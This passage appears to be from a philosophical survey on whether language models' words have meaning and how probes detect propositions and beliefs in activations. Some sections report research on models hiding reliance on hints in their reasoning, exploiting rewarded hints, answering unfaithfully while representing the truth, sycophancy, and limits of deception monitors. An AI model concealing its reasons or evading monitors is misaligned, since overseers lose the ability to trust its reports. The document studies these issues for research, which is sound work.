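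No probe or intervention could reveal that difference. A researcher who ascribes wide content to a model therefore relies on facts about where its training text came from, as well as on its activations. These facts are easy to supply, since all our text comes from Earth. Narrow content doesn't depend on them, but it is awkward to put in a that-clause, because "that water is wet" already mentions our liquid. Chalmers uses the phrase "the clear liquid around here" to try to describe what the doubles share. For a model, "here" would have to mean the place where people wrote its training text, since the location of the computer is irrelevant.

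Twin Earth is also an apparent problem for the constitutive reading of Dummett's requirement, but a follower of Dummett can answer it by counting speakers' surroundings as part of use. The doubles seem to use "water" in the same way and mean different things by it. However, they apply the word to different liquids, and once chemists have analysed these, only the speaker on Twin Earth will go on calling XYZ "water". The two models differ in use in this sense only if their exchanges with people who drink and bathe in the local liquid are part of a shared practice.

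### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that reference depends on history but think it also requires intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else sees a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most of us would still judge that what she said is false, so her intention helps to determine what "bat" means here, even against the more natural interpretation. Pronouns and words like "tall" often work the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any string of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and that the speaker's intentions connect her words with the conventions of one of them. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear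 in Canadian English.

They allow Sita's intentions to be implicit. She need not think about conventions while she talks, but she must have an inner concept for each sense of "bat", and the one in her current thought must explain why she says the word. Their second premise is that language models have no implicit intentions. A model, they argue, encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word concerns an animal or sports equipment. They add that a model learns only which tokens tend to follow which, so a model that gives directions to New York University has no memories of the place. If both premises hold, a model's outputs mean nothing. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "a bat is a mammal", there is no fact about what "bat" means, and readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence.

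The first premise is plausible for people, but the second depends partly on a mistake about transformers. Grindrod (2024) points out in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the vector for "bat" starts out the same in every text, but attention then changes it according to the context. The activation at "bat" after a question about flying mammals will differ from the one in a report of a cricket match, and the difference affects what the model writes next. This is close to the kind of inner difference that Hattiangadi and Schoubye look for in Sita. The experiments that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also suggest that models store something about places, even if what they store falls short of a belief.

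Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that even context-dependent vectors are open to many interpretations. But so are the firings of Sita's neurons, and the same argument would wrongly imply that she has no concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that a program usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers. Sita differs in this respect, but the difference disappears if the program always picks the most probable token, and it would be strange if changing that setting gave the outputs a meaning.

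### How a model might inherit a name

Kripke thought that passing on a name requires intending to use it as others did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark has no such intention, so she is not using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the intention can require very little sophistication, since a child can use names correctly without being able to explain what reference is. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

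Koch assumes that models have no mental states like ours and argues that their words can refer anyway. People can start using a name in a new way, so it matters whether they intend to. Developers build a model to use words as its training text does, and Koch thinks this design preserves reference as well as an intention would. The argument is weaker than it looks, because models can also depart from the old use of a name when the conversation calls for it. If a user tells a chatbot that Napoleon is her aardvark and asks what he should eat, the chatbot will answer about the aardvark. What "Napoleon" refers to must therefore depend on the particular conversation as well as on the model's general design.

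Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch's argument is needlessly controversial and starts instead from J. L. Austin's distinction between phatic, locutionary and illocutionary acts. Someone who does not know Swahili performs a phatic act if she utters "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. If she also knows that it means that the dog barks, she performs a locutionary act, and if she commits herself to its truth, as in an assertion, she performs an illocutionary act. Words keep their usual meaning even in a phatic act, which is why a person can say something true without knowing what she has said. Green argues that models are sensitive to grammar, so they perform at least phatic acts, and their words have their ordinary meanings.

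In his response, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch objects that even a phatic act requires an intention to utter words of a particular language. If an English speaker coughs and the noise happens to sound like "go", she has not said "go". Green has a good answer available, since sensitivity to grammar helps to explain a model's sentences but not the cough.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a position between these views and the sceptical one. It argues that a model's uses of names are not links in human chains of communication, but that its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, similarly hold that a model's text can have a derived meaning, somewhat as a photocopy of a book does. The model writes new sentences, but how it writes them depends causally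 on whether text is intelligible.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this sensitivity. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that meaning makes no difference to the model. The test is unfair because it holds fixed the texts through which meaning affects the model. A newspaper reader's beliefs would also stay the same if events changed and the newspaper did not. She is still sensitive to events, because they normally change what the newspaper prints. Similarly, what people mean normally affects what they write, and so affects a model trained on their writing.

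### Theories of mind and theories of language

Grindrod suspects that the sceptics have been applying the wrong kind of theory. Theories of mental content aim to explain what makes an inner state represent something. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply such a theory to language models, requiring both a causal link to the thing represented and a function that concerns the world. A frog's visual state represents flies partly because its visual system is for catching flies. Predicting the next token does not seem to be a function of this kind, since a model could learn to do it for an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Mollo and Millière suggest that human feedback gives a model such a function when people reward it for true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should make the difference between meaning and no meaning.

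The objection that reinforcement learning is only a finishing touch is weaker than it was. Developers now use this method, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train models to solve mathematical problems and write working programs, and much of their recent progress has come from it. Whether rewarding a model for correct proofs gives its states a function that concerns the world is a separate question, which bears more on its activations than on its words.

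Grindrod applies theories of linguistic content to the words that language models produce. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who have dealings with the person named, from its consumers, who rely on information from the producers. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we all use it perfectly well. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too, but he has to modify Evans's account, which requires a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. He also applies Ruth Millikan's view that a word gets its meaning from a function that explains why people keep reproducing it. A program that picks each word based only on the previous one captures little of that function, whereas a language model has learned from a vast record of the circumstances in which people used the word.

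Grindrod can accept that intentions helped create linguistic conventions, but he denies that every later use requires an intention. This seems right for a sentence's conventional meaning. His claim that models are only consumers applies less well to current systems. Many of them can examine a photograph and describe an object that nobody has written about, which is at least part of what a producer does.

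### Meaning as a role in inference

Inferentialists, also called conceptual role theorists, hold that a word's meaning comes from the inferences people draw with it. On this view, to mean conjunction by "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used this idea in 2022 to argue that models' words have meaning, because models learn the relations between words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same structure as the rule for "and" without meaning anything. They are right about a single connective, but a model's inferences are much richer. It can infer "This is a tree" and "It will lose its leaves in winter" from "This is an elm", and few circuits have a structure like that. However, the doubles on Twin Earth draw all the same inferences with "water", so inferential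 role can give a word at most its narrow content.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the positions by whether they allow models this inferential kind of meaning and whether they also allow them reference. Bender and Koller allow neither. Baggio and Murphy, replying to Mandelkern and Linzen, allow only inferential meaning. Koch allows reference as well, through chains of use, as do Mandelkern and Linzen. Mollo and Millière allow reference through such chains only for models that have learned from human feedback. In earlier work, Søgaard explained reference by a match between the structure of a model's vectors and that of the world. He now thinks both explanations are needed, chains of use for proper names and matching structure for words like those for colours.

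Søgaard's evidence for structure comes partly from translation. If one model learns from English text and another from German, their vectors form such similar patterns that a program can align them without a dictionary and match words with their translations. Researchers have also aligned the vectors of language models with those of image models. Søgaard calls this "weak" reference because it connects words with other representations of the world rather than directly with the world.

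He objects to relying on chains of use alone because they are too easy to join. Suppose two models learned from the same text, and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the connection between slamming and doors, and the other on an accidental connection between Benny and doors. Both are equally well connected to earlier use, but only the first seems to understand the sentence.

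Søgaard also rejects the restriction to feedback. If feedback left a model's weights unchanged, the restriction would imply that the model understood language while an identical copy without the feedback did not. That result is strange, but we must already accept from Twin Earth cases that identical systems can refer to different things. The objection works only if understanding, unlike reference, depends entirely on what is inside the system. This assumption is reasonable, and it is a good reason to distinguish understanding from reference.

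### What the sentence means and what the system means

Green, like Mandelkern and Linzen, separates the meaning of words from what a speaker means by them. In his example, a neighbour points out "that deerhound" when the dog is a wolfhound. She refers to the wolfhound, although her words refer to dogs of another breed. So even if a model's sentence "This is a test" means that this is a test, it does not follow that the model means it. The sentences on the tape in Block's machine have meanings because programmers wrote them, but nobody would take them as evidence that the machine grasps anything.

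The arguments from inherited reference therefore don't establish that a model has the grasp of meaning Dummett requires of a speaker. They show that a sentence can be about Peano even if whoever produced it knows almost nothing about him, so a meaningful output is weak evidence of understanding. What a model does with the sentence afterwards is better evidence. In a single conversation, a chatbot can give reasons for a claim, draw consequences from it, answer objections and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong. The model that relied on Benny to predict the door would soon make mistakes if someone asked about other people slamming things.

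A sceptic may say that asserting something also means taking on a lasting commitment. A person who withdraws a claim on Monday can be criticised for repeating it on Tuesday, whereas a model with no record of Monday's conversation may repeat the claim to everyone. This is a reason to doubt that models assert things in the full sense. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they grasp what the sentences mean, since a person with severe amnesia might also repeat a withdrawn claim while understanding every word. For the purposes of the manifestation requirement, it seems fair to treat a capable model's use of a sentence as linguistic use when the model can also reason with the sentence and correct it. This leaves open whether the model is a full member of the practice.

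### When an assertion does not express a belief

A sincere speaker asserts what she believes. If a model has states that represent the world as being a certain way, its sentences can fail to match those states even when it uses words correctly.

Role-play complicates the question of whether a model's outputs count as linguistic practice. A model learns from text by people with many different opinions and by novelists who invent characters, and it can continue text in any of their voices. If asked to write as a man who thinks the moon landings were faked, it will produce his arguments, as an actor speaks lines without committing himself to them. With a model, it can be hard to say where the performance ends, because the helpful assistant that answers ordinary questions is also a character that developers have trained it to play.

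The effect of training a model to please people is harder to see. If human raters prefer answers that agree with them, feedback will reward agreement, and the model may praise a weak essay even if its activations distinguish weak essays from strong ones. Developers can produce the same effect through instructions, for example by instructing a model to recommend one company's products or to deny that it has instructions. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's statement that it has no opinions may repeat what it was trained to say and be little evidence about its internal states.

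Besides rewording a question, researchers can vary the role and the incentives, and see whether the answer survives.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Models that write out their reasoning before answering seem to offer something better than a bare assertion. The reasoning is called faithful if it states what led to the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and others placed it in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned relying on the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

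They also trained a model in environments that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

The results show that written reasoning can leave out a decisive cause, but not that it usually misleads, because a model can take an answer from a hint without working anything out in writing. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hints harder to use, so that the models had to work through them step by step. The models then revealed in their reasoning what they were doing. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model cannot do the task without it, though even then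 the text may omit why the model pursued the task.

### Reports of injected concepts

To check a model's report about its own state, a researcher needs to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) created the state himself. He found a direction for a concept by comparing a model's activations on text about the concept with those on text about other things. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the direction to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. For instance, after he injected a direction for text in capital letters, the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

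Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when it was injected at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Steering can make a model mention a concept without detecting the injection, but Opus 4.1 often reported an injected thought before it had written any word that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not simply make the model answer yes to unrelated questions.

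Another of his experiments comes close to testing whether a model meant what it said. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's earlier reply and asked whether it had intended the word. The model usually said it was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations and not only on the text. But the model was wrong when it accepted the word, since the researcher had chosen it.

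This ability seems narrow. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, also got a success rate of 20% with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. But performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, such as by asking the model to pick the injected concept from a list. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, with an accuracy of up to 70%, compared with 25% for guessing.

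### What outputs can support

On the constitutive reading, these failures matter less than one might expect, because a model that hides its reliance on a hint may still grasp what it conceals, as the liar who took the money does. The model can show this by using the sentence "The metadata gives the answer" correctly when someone asks about metadata. Its outputs can therefore establish that it has the capacity to use a sentence, including in reasoning and correction, and on this reading grasping the content consists in having that capacity. But outputs alone do not show which of the contents it grasps the model is currently relying on.

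On the evidential reading, outputs can also support claims about particular states, but a report of a state can be stronger evidence than the absence of a report. Suppose a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials, and the model detects 20% of the injections and raises no false alarms. When the model reports an injection, there almost certainly was one. When it reports nothing, the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the model misses most injections. Similarly, if a model didn't mention that it took a conversation to be a test, that would be only weak evidence that it didn't take it to be one.

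## Criteria for finding propositions and beliefs in activations

If a model's silence is only weak evidence that it lacks a state, researchers who suspect the state is there have to look for it in the activations, and they need to know what would count as finding it. Philosophers have proposed criteria that experiments can test, some for whether a state has content at all and others for whether it is a belief.

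### Information, internal use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network at a single activation vector. An upstream part turns each input s into the vector h(s), and a downstream part turns h(s) into an output, which may be better or worse for some task. Harding asks when the vectors for all the inputs, taken together, represent a property of those inputs, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. She gives three criteria:

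- *Information:* the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- *Use:* the system uses this information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation:* the activation for an input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding's example is an imaginary mistake by BERT, an early language model, after further training to judge whether sentences are grammatical. BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation is right only if activations generally differ between nouns and verbs, later layers rely on the difference, and the activation for "waltzes" is the kind typical of verbs. Harding counts a representation as incorrect if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks. We can state the error here with a that-clause, "that 'waltzes' is a verb".

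Something can carry information without knowing anything. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about which animals have passed. The philosopher Fred Dretske uses "information" in a strict sense, in which nothing carries the information that there is a fire unless there is a fire. Goldstein and Levinstein note that representing something can't simply be carrying information in this sense, since a representation can be false.

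A statistical sense of "information" avoids the problem. Suppose half the words in a test are nouns and the other half are verbs, but 95% of the words whose activations fall in a certain region are nouns. An activation in that region then carries information about whether a word is a noun, even in the 5% of cases where the word is a verb. Probes measure this kind of information.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts an information criterion nearly identical to Harding's but rejects Harding's misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures, and the paper replies that neither explains anything on its own. This seems right, because BERT could classify "waltzes" correctly and still reject the sentence through a later mistake. But a state that could not be wrong would not have propositional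 content, so the possibility of error must remain a criterion for anyone who wants to describe a model's states with that-clauses.

Harding treats her criteria as building blocks that different theories of representation can combine differently, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. She applies them only to parts of a system. A part of BERT may represent "waltzes" as a verb without BERT as a whole believing anything about the word.

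### Internal use and Dummett's use

Harding's second criterion concerns internal use, so an intervention can test it. If changing activations from the noun pattern to the verb pattern makes BERT reject sentences it used to accept, later layers were relying on the difference. Dummett meant linguistic use, and BERT has none in Harding's example, because it only outputs the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" and cannot state that a word is a noun or give a reason for thinking so.

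A successful intervention shows only that one part of BERT affects another, not that BERT grasps the concept of a noun. Nor does a chatbot's competent discussion of nouns show that it draws on the direction a probe found.

Confusing internal use with linguistic use would also make it impossible to describe a hidden belief. A model with a hidden belief has a state that shapes its plans and inferences as a belief would, but its assertions contradict that belief. A researcher with only one notion of use would have to say that the model both uses the belief and doesn't use it.

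### Binding concepts into a proposition

The content of the state that represents "waltzes" as a verb has a simple structure, because the activation's position determines which word it is about. To represent a passage such as "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru.", the model also has to link Greg to Italy and Laura to Peru, which researchers call binding. Swapping the countries changes the meaning but keeps the same names and countries, so a list of active concepts would not distinguish the two versions, just as it could not distinguish Chalmers's "kill humans" from "don't kill humans".

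*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a probe that reads both the concepts and the links. For Greg and Laura, it should return LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Peru). The probe first finds the concepts. For each country, the researchers averaged its associated activations and subtracted the average over all countries, which gave one direction per country. At each token, the probe picks the country whose direction best matches the activation, or none if every match is too weak. Similar probes find names, occupations and foods.

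To find the links, they used an earlier discovery by Feng and Steinhardt that the activation at a name or a country is roughly a sum of two parts:

Z_name = f(name) + b_name(k)

Z_country = g(country) + b_country(k)

The f and g parts depend on the name or country itself, and the b parts depend on which pair, k, it belongs to. For example, Greg and Italy have k = 0, and Laura and Peru have k = 1. Feng and colleagues looked for a matrix H that makes the score b_name(k)ᵀ H b_country(k′) high only when k = k′. They moved the b parts of the two pairs to their midpoints, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they worked out which small changes, made together to the activations for a name and a country, would restore the right answer. The probe matches each country with the name that gives it the highest score.

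This part of the activations also passes a test of internal use. When the researchers swapped it between two names, the model answered as if the two people had exchanged countries. The swap required only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in each activation.

The researchers tested the probe on Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Meta's Llama 2. Each passage contained six propositions, giving the country, occupation and favourite food of each of two people. They trained the probe only on simple templates, then tested it on short stories and their Spanish translations. They compared the probe with asking the model about the passage. The table gives the share of passages for which each method got all six propositions right.

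| Passages | Probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% |
| Stories | 55% | 93% |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% |
| Templates preceded by "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer Spanish questions wrongly | 9% | 0% |

Getting all six right is a strict standard. Feng and colleagues also divided the number of propositions that were both decoded and correct by the number that were either decoded or correct. On this measure, the probe scored 0.90 for stories and 0.78 for Spanish stories. After the model was trained to give wrong answers, the probe still scored 0.68, while the model's answers scored zero.

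Feng and colleagues conclude that a model can internally represent a passage accurately while answering unfaithfully. The result for "Always answer the opposite" is weaker evidence for this than the Spanish result, because a model has to work out the right answer before it can give the opposite one, and it was instructed to give the opposite. In the Spanish case, the passage contained no instruction to answer wrongly. In another test, passages gave people's genders and occupations, and some passages went against stereotype. Both the model's answers and the probe's readings were biased towards the stereotype, though the probe's readings much less so. Some of the bias therefore seems to affect how the model links concepts, not only how it answers.

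The researchers go too far in describing the decoded propositions as the model's beliefs about the passage, because the probe would presumably return the same propositions if the passage came from a novel. The probe also finds only part of each proposition in the activations, the link between a person and a country. The researchers supply the relation themselves. In these passages a person is only ever linked to a country by living there, so the program outputs "LivesIn" whenever it finds such a link. It would probably output LivesIn(Greg, Italy) for "Greg has never been to Italy" too.

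Verbs like "deceive" need a richer kind of binding, because it matters who does what to whom. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, compare "the model plans to deceive the user" with "the user plans to deceive the model". They test whether the difference in roles appears in the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the residual stream that other researchers had proposed monitoring for signs of deception. The workspace is made up of directions that each make the model more likely to produce a particular word, so its contents are easy to read as a list of words.

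The experiments used three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters and sentences that varied word order and grammatical construction independently of the roles. Linear probes on the full residual stream identified the roles almost perfectly, but probes on the workspace did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that read only the workspace could therefore detect a plan to deceive someone without identifying who planned to deceive whom.

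Facts that change within a passage raise a further difficulty. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines passages in which objects move between boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent encoding of the overall state at the final token. The model may work out what is in a box only when asked, and then there would be no stored list of propositions to read. High accuracy in such tests can also be misleading. If a passage mentions 21 objects and a box holds three, a probe that marks every object as absent is right about 18 of the 21.

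### Four standards for belief

A state that represents Greg as living in Italy might be part of a belief, a supposition or a story. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes criteria for telling when a state is belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns them a degree of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. They call this an internal representation of truth.

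They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs do not work on it. Suppose we ask someone for her credence in P and she reports x. We pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if P is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If her real credence is p, she expects to receive

p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

which is highest when x = p. With a credence of 0.8, she expects 84 cents if she reports it honestly and only 80 cents if she claims to be certain. But a language model can't receive the money, and might not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that a model's behaviour was too limited to reveal its beliefs. That was a stronger point in 2024 than it is now that developers use models as agents that plan and act.

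*Accuracy* is Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answers. We ascribe beliefs to a model partly to explain why it does so well, and true beliefs would explain that. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but decided that this would be much harder to test. A drawback of requiring accuracy is that a probe could lose accuracy by reading a model correctly. For example, Slocum and colleagues trained models on thousands of documents that gave the wrong temperature for baking cakes, and a probe that marked that temperature as true might be reading those models correctly.

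*Coherence* requires the scores to be consistent with one another. The same probe should also work for sentences joined by "and" or "or", and sentences with the same meaning should get the same score, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup".

*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across different subjects. If a direction marked truths about cities but falsehoods about numbers, a researcher could not use it on a subject unless she already knew the model's beliefs about that subject.

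*Use*, which again means internal use, requires the model to employ the representation as a belief when determining its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between record players that cost $50 and $75. If a researcher shifts its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false and the model then recommends the $75 one as cheaper, the model was using that representation to give its advice. This test is harder to apply than the one for nouns and verbs, because a belief's effect on the output depends on the model's other goals. For example, an honest model and a deceitful one both benefit from true beliefs but write different things.

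Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy standard with Harding's information criterion. They do not list misrepresentation separately, because a mechanism that marks sentences as true can mark false ones as true. All four of their standards come in degrees, and the better an internal state meets them, the more useful it is to treat that state as a belief.

Unlike the other criteria, uniformity depends on the interpreter's methods. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include it because it makes a representation useful to us, and they accept that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way. Uniformity is easier to defend as evidence of belief than as part of what belief is. It is reasonable to want it in a measuring instrument, but it would be odd if a model gained beliefs when someone invented a better probe.

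### Two small tests

Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to P, "The Nile is longer than the Amazon", and 0.5 to not-P. If these are credences, they are incoherent, because credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1 and these add up to 1.3. Someone with these credences would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if P is true and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if P is false. She would spend $1.30 and get back $1 whether or not P is true.

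The failure may lie in the probe rather than the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that many probes measure an activation's distance from a boundary and convert it to a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 may mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe can't classify the activation. They also reject the assumption that a model's support for a statement and for its negation must add up to 1, since it may have little support for either. Scores of 0.1 for both a statement about an unknown town and its negation would make sense as measures of support, but not as credences. If 0.8 and 0.5 also measure support, they mean that the model has evidence on both sides, which doesn't establish what it believes.

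Passing the negation test is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth. A probe that returned 0.5 for every sentence would pass, and so would one that gave every truth 0.1 and every falsehood 0.9. Testing compound sentences rules out both probes, because "P or not-P" has to score 1 and "P and Q" can't score higher than P. But a probe could pass these tests too while tracking some other property, such as truth in the world of a novel, since the statements that are true in a novel can also be consistent with one another.

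The second test concerns accuracy. Suppose we have 100 sentences, of which 90 are either both true and commonly said or neither. The other ten include "People use only ten per cent of their brains", which is commonly said but false. A probe that tracked only what people commonly say would get 90 right, about the same as a probe that tracked truth but made random errors on one sentence in ten. Only the other ten sentences distinguish the probes, because the first gets all of them wrong and the second gets about nine right. Adding 900 more sentences on which truth and common opinion agree would raise the first probe's score to 99% without providing any more evidence that it tracks truth.

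The ten sentences could mislead a researcher if the model believes the myth about brains. A perfect probe for the model's beliefs would then give the common answer, and a researcher who checked it against the facts would conclude that it was tracking the wrong thing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out more generally that researchers train probes on labels that reflect human knowledge, which may not match the model's. To find out whether the model believes the myth, researchers have to check whether it uses the myth in its reasoning, for instance when someone asks how much of the brain a patient could lose without harm.

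### How truth probes have performed

The first truth probes had this problem, detecting a property that coincided with truth in their data rather than truth itself. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations, and it was highly accurate on their data. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" and "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they negated the sentences in a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about chance, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

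Burns and colleagues had instead trained a probe to give coherent scores without using labels for which sentences were true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this probe also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. They think the method failed because too many properties other than truth are roughly coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners.

Marks and Tegmark then looked for more reliable truth directions. To test them, they asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted the model's activations along the truth direction, and measured the change in the probabilities of "True" and "False". But the direction sometimes differed even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. A researcher commenting on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that, among Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70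 billion parameters, truth probes transferred better between subjects in the larger ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a much broader test, on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They wrote roughly 22,700 statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean, and negated about half of them. Besides true and false statements, they included some about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model could have learned anything about these, so the researchers labelled them "neither".

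Three older kinds of probe did moderately well on the subject they were trained on, but less well on the other two. They also often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. Most of them read only the last token of a sentence, and their performance dropped sharply when the researchers applied them to every token. A stable reading of the model's view should not depend so much on which token the probe reads, although tokens before the end of a claim can't yet show whether it is true. When asked directly, models tended to favour one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, called too many statements false.

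The researchers' own probe, sAwMIL, learns which tokens matter and has separate directions for true, false and neither. It outputs a set of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It transferred better to new subjects than the other probes, and its performance held up when applied to whole sentences.

Its directions for truth and falsehood were not opposites. The researchers used a measure that is 1 if two directions lie on one line and 2 if they are at right angles, and the average was 1.93. This counts against a single scale running from false to true in these models. The models may still be coherent, because two separate scores can be consistent with each other.

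The third label is more doubtful. "Staakess" is an odd string that was presumably absent from the model's training data, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar names rather than a lack of opinion. A better test would use familiar words in a question that nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves want further checks on whether invented names are a good substitute for real ignorance.

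They also steered the models along each probe's truth direction and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random word of the same length. The difference, divided by the unexplained variation in the results, was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for a probe of the kind Marks and Tegmark used. An older probe called TTPD reached 0.411, though it was poor at classifying statements and transferring to new subjects. A direction can therefore have a strong and fairly specific effect on what a model writes without being a good guide to what the model takes to be true, so a successful intervention is not enough to establish belief, even in a system that uses language.

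These results cover simple English statements about how two things are related. The models are also small by current standards, so the results may understate what is possible now if probes transfer better in larger models.

### Sentences in the test

All these tests begin with language. A truth probe needs a sentence to classify, and the sentence gets its meaning from English. Researchers tend to use words even when they seem to be testing a model for a bare proposition. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes a probe for what a model represents about beakers of coloured liquid. To represent the proposition that a certain beaker held a certain liquid, the researchers wrote it as an English sentence and encoded the sentence with a language model. Feng and colleagues do not feed candidate propositions to the model, but their probe recovers propositions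 just stated in the passage the model reads.

A perfect truth probe would give an interpreter a list of the sentences a speaker holds true, which is roughly what Davidson started from. The list would be very valuable, especially if the speaker might be lying. But the case of Rome and Oslo shows that it would not settle what the words refer to. The probe detects an attitude towards a sentence, and we rely on the sentence's meaning in English to identify the proposition.

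Herrmann and Levinstein recognise the difficulty and suggest looking at how a model itself represents possibilities, without relying on sentences. Until someone does this, truth probes are best suited to models whose use of the sentences we already understand. This is appropriate on the constitutive reading, because a model's grasp of "This is a test" consists in its ability to use the sentence, and the probe only has to show whether the model accepts it. On the evidential reading it is a limitation, since a model might represent something for which its training text had no words. Truth probes also can't be applied to an Othello network, because they classify sentences and the network's inputs are moves.

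### Whether models have to be coherent

A different objection is that language models may not be subject to a norm of coherence. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, because she violates a norm that applies to her. Something is arational if no such norm applies to it, as with a toaster. If language models are also arational, their contradictory scores are not a failing.

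Hofweber and colleagues argue that even if a language model's internal states represent the world, they are not beliefs, because their falsity alone doesn't make them defective. A false belief is defective even if it benefits the person who holds it, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its internal states succeed if they help it do so. A false representation of the world might help more than a true one if it were simpler and fitted the text equally well.

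They do not extend this conclusion to every language model. When people rate a model's answers and further training rewards truthful ones, truth can become one of the standards for the model's states, which makes those states beliefs. They conclude that coherence norms apply to only some language models. They also propose a measure of credence that uses only the model's next-token probabilities. This measure requires no probe and ties strength of belief to what the model is disposed to write.

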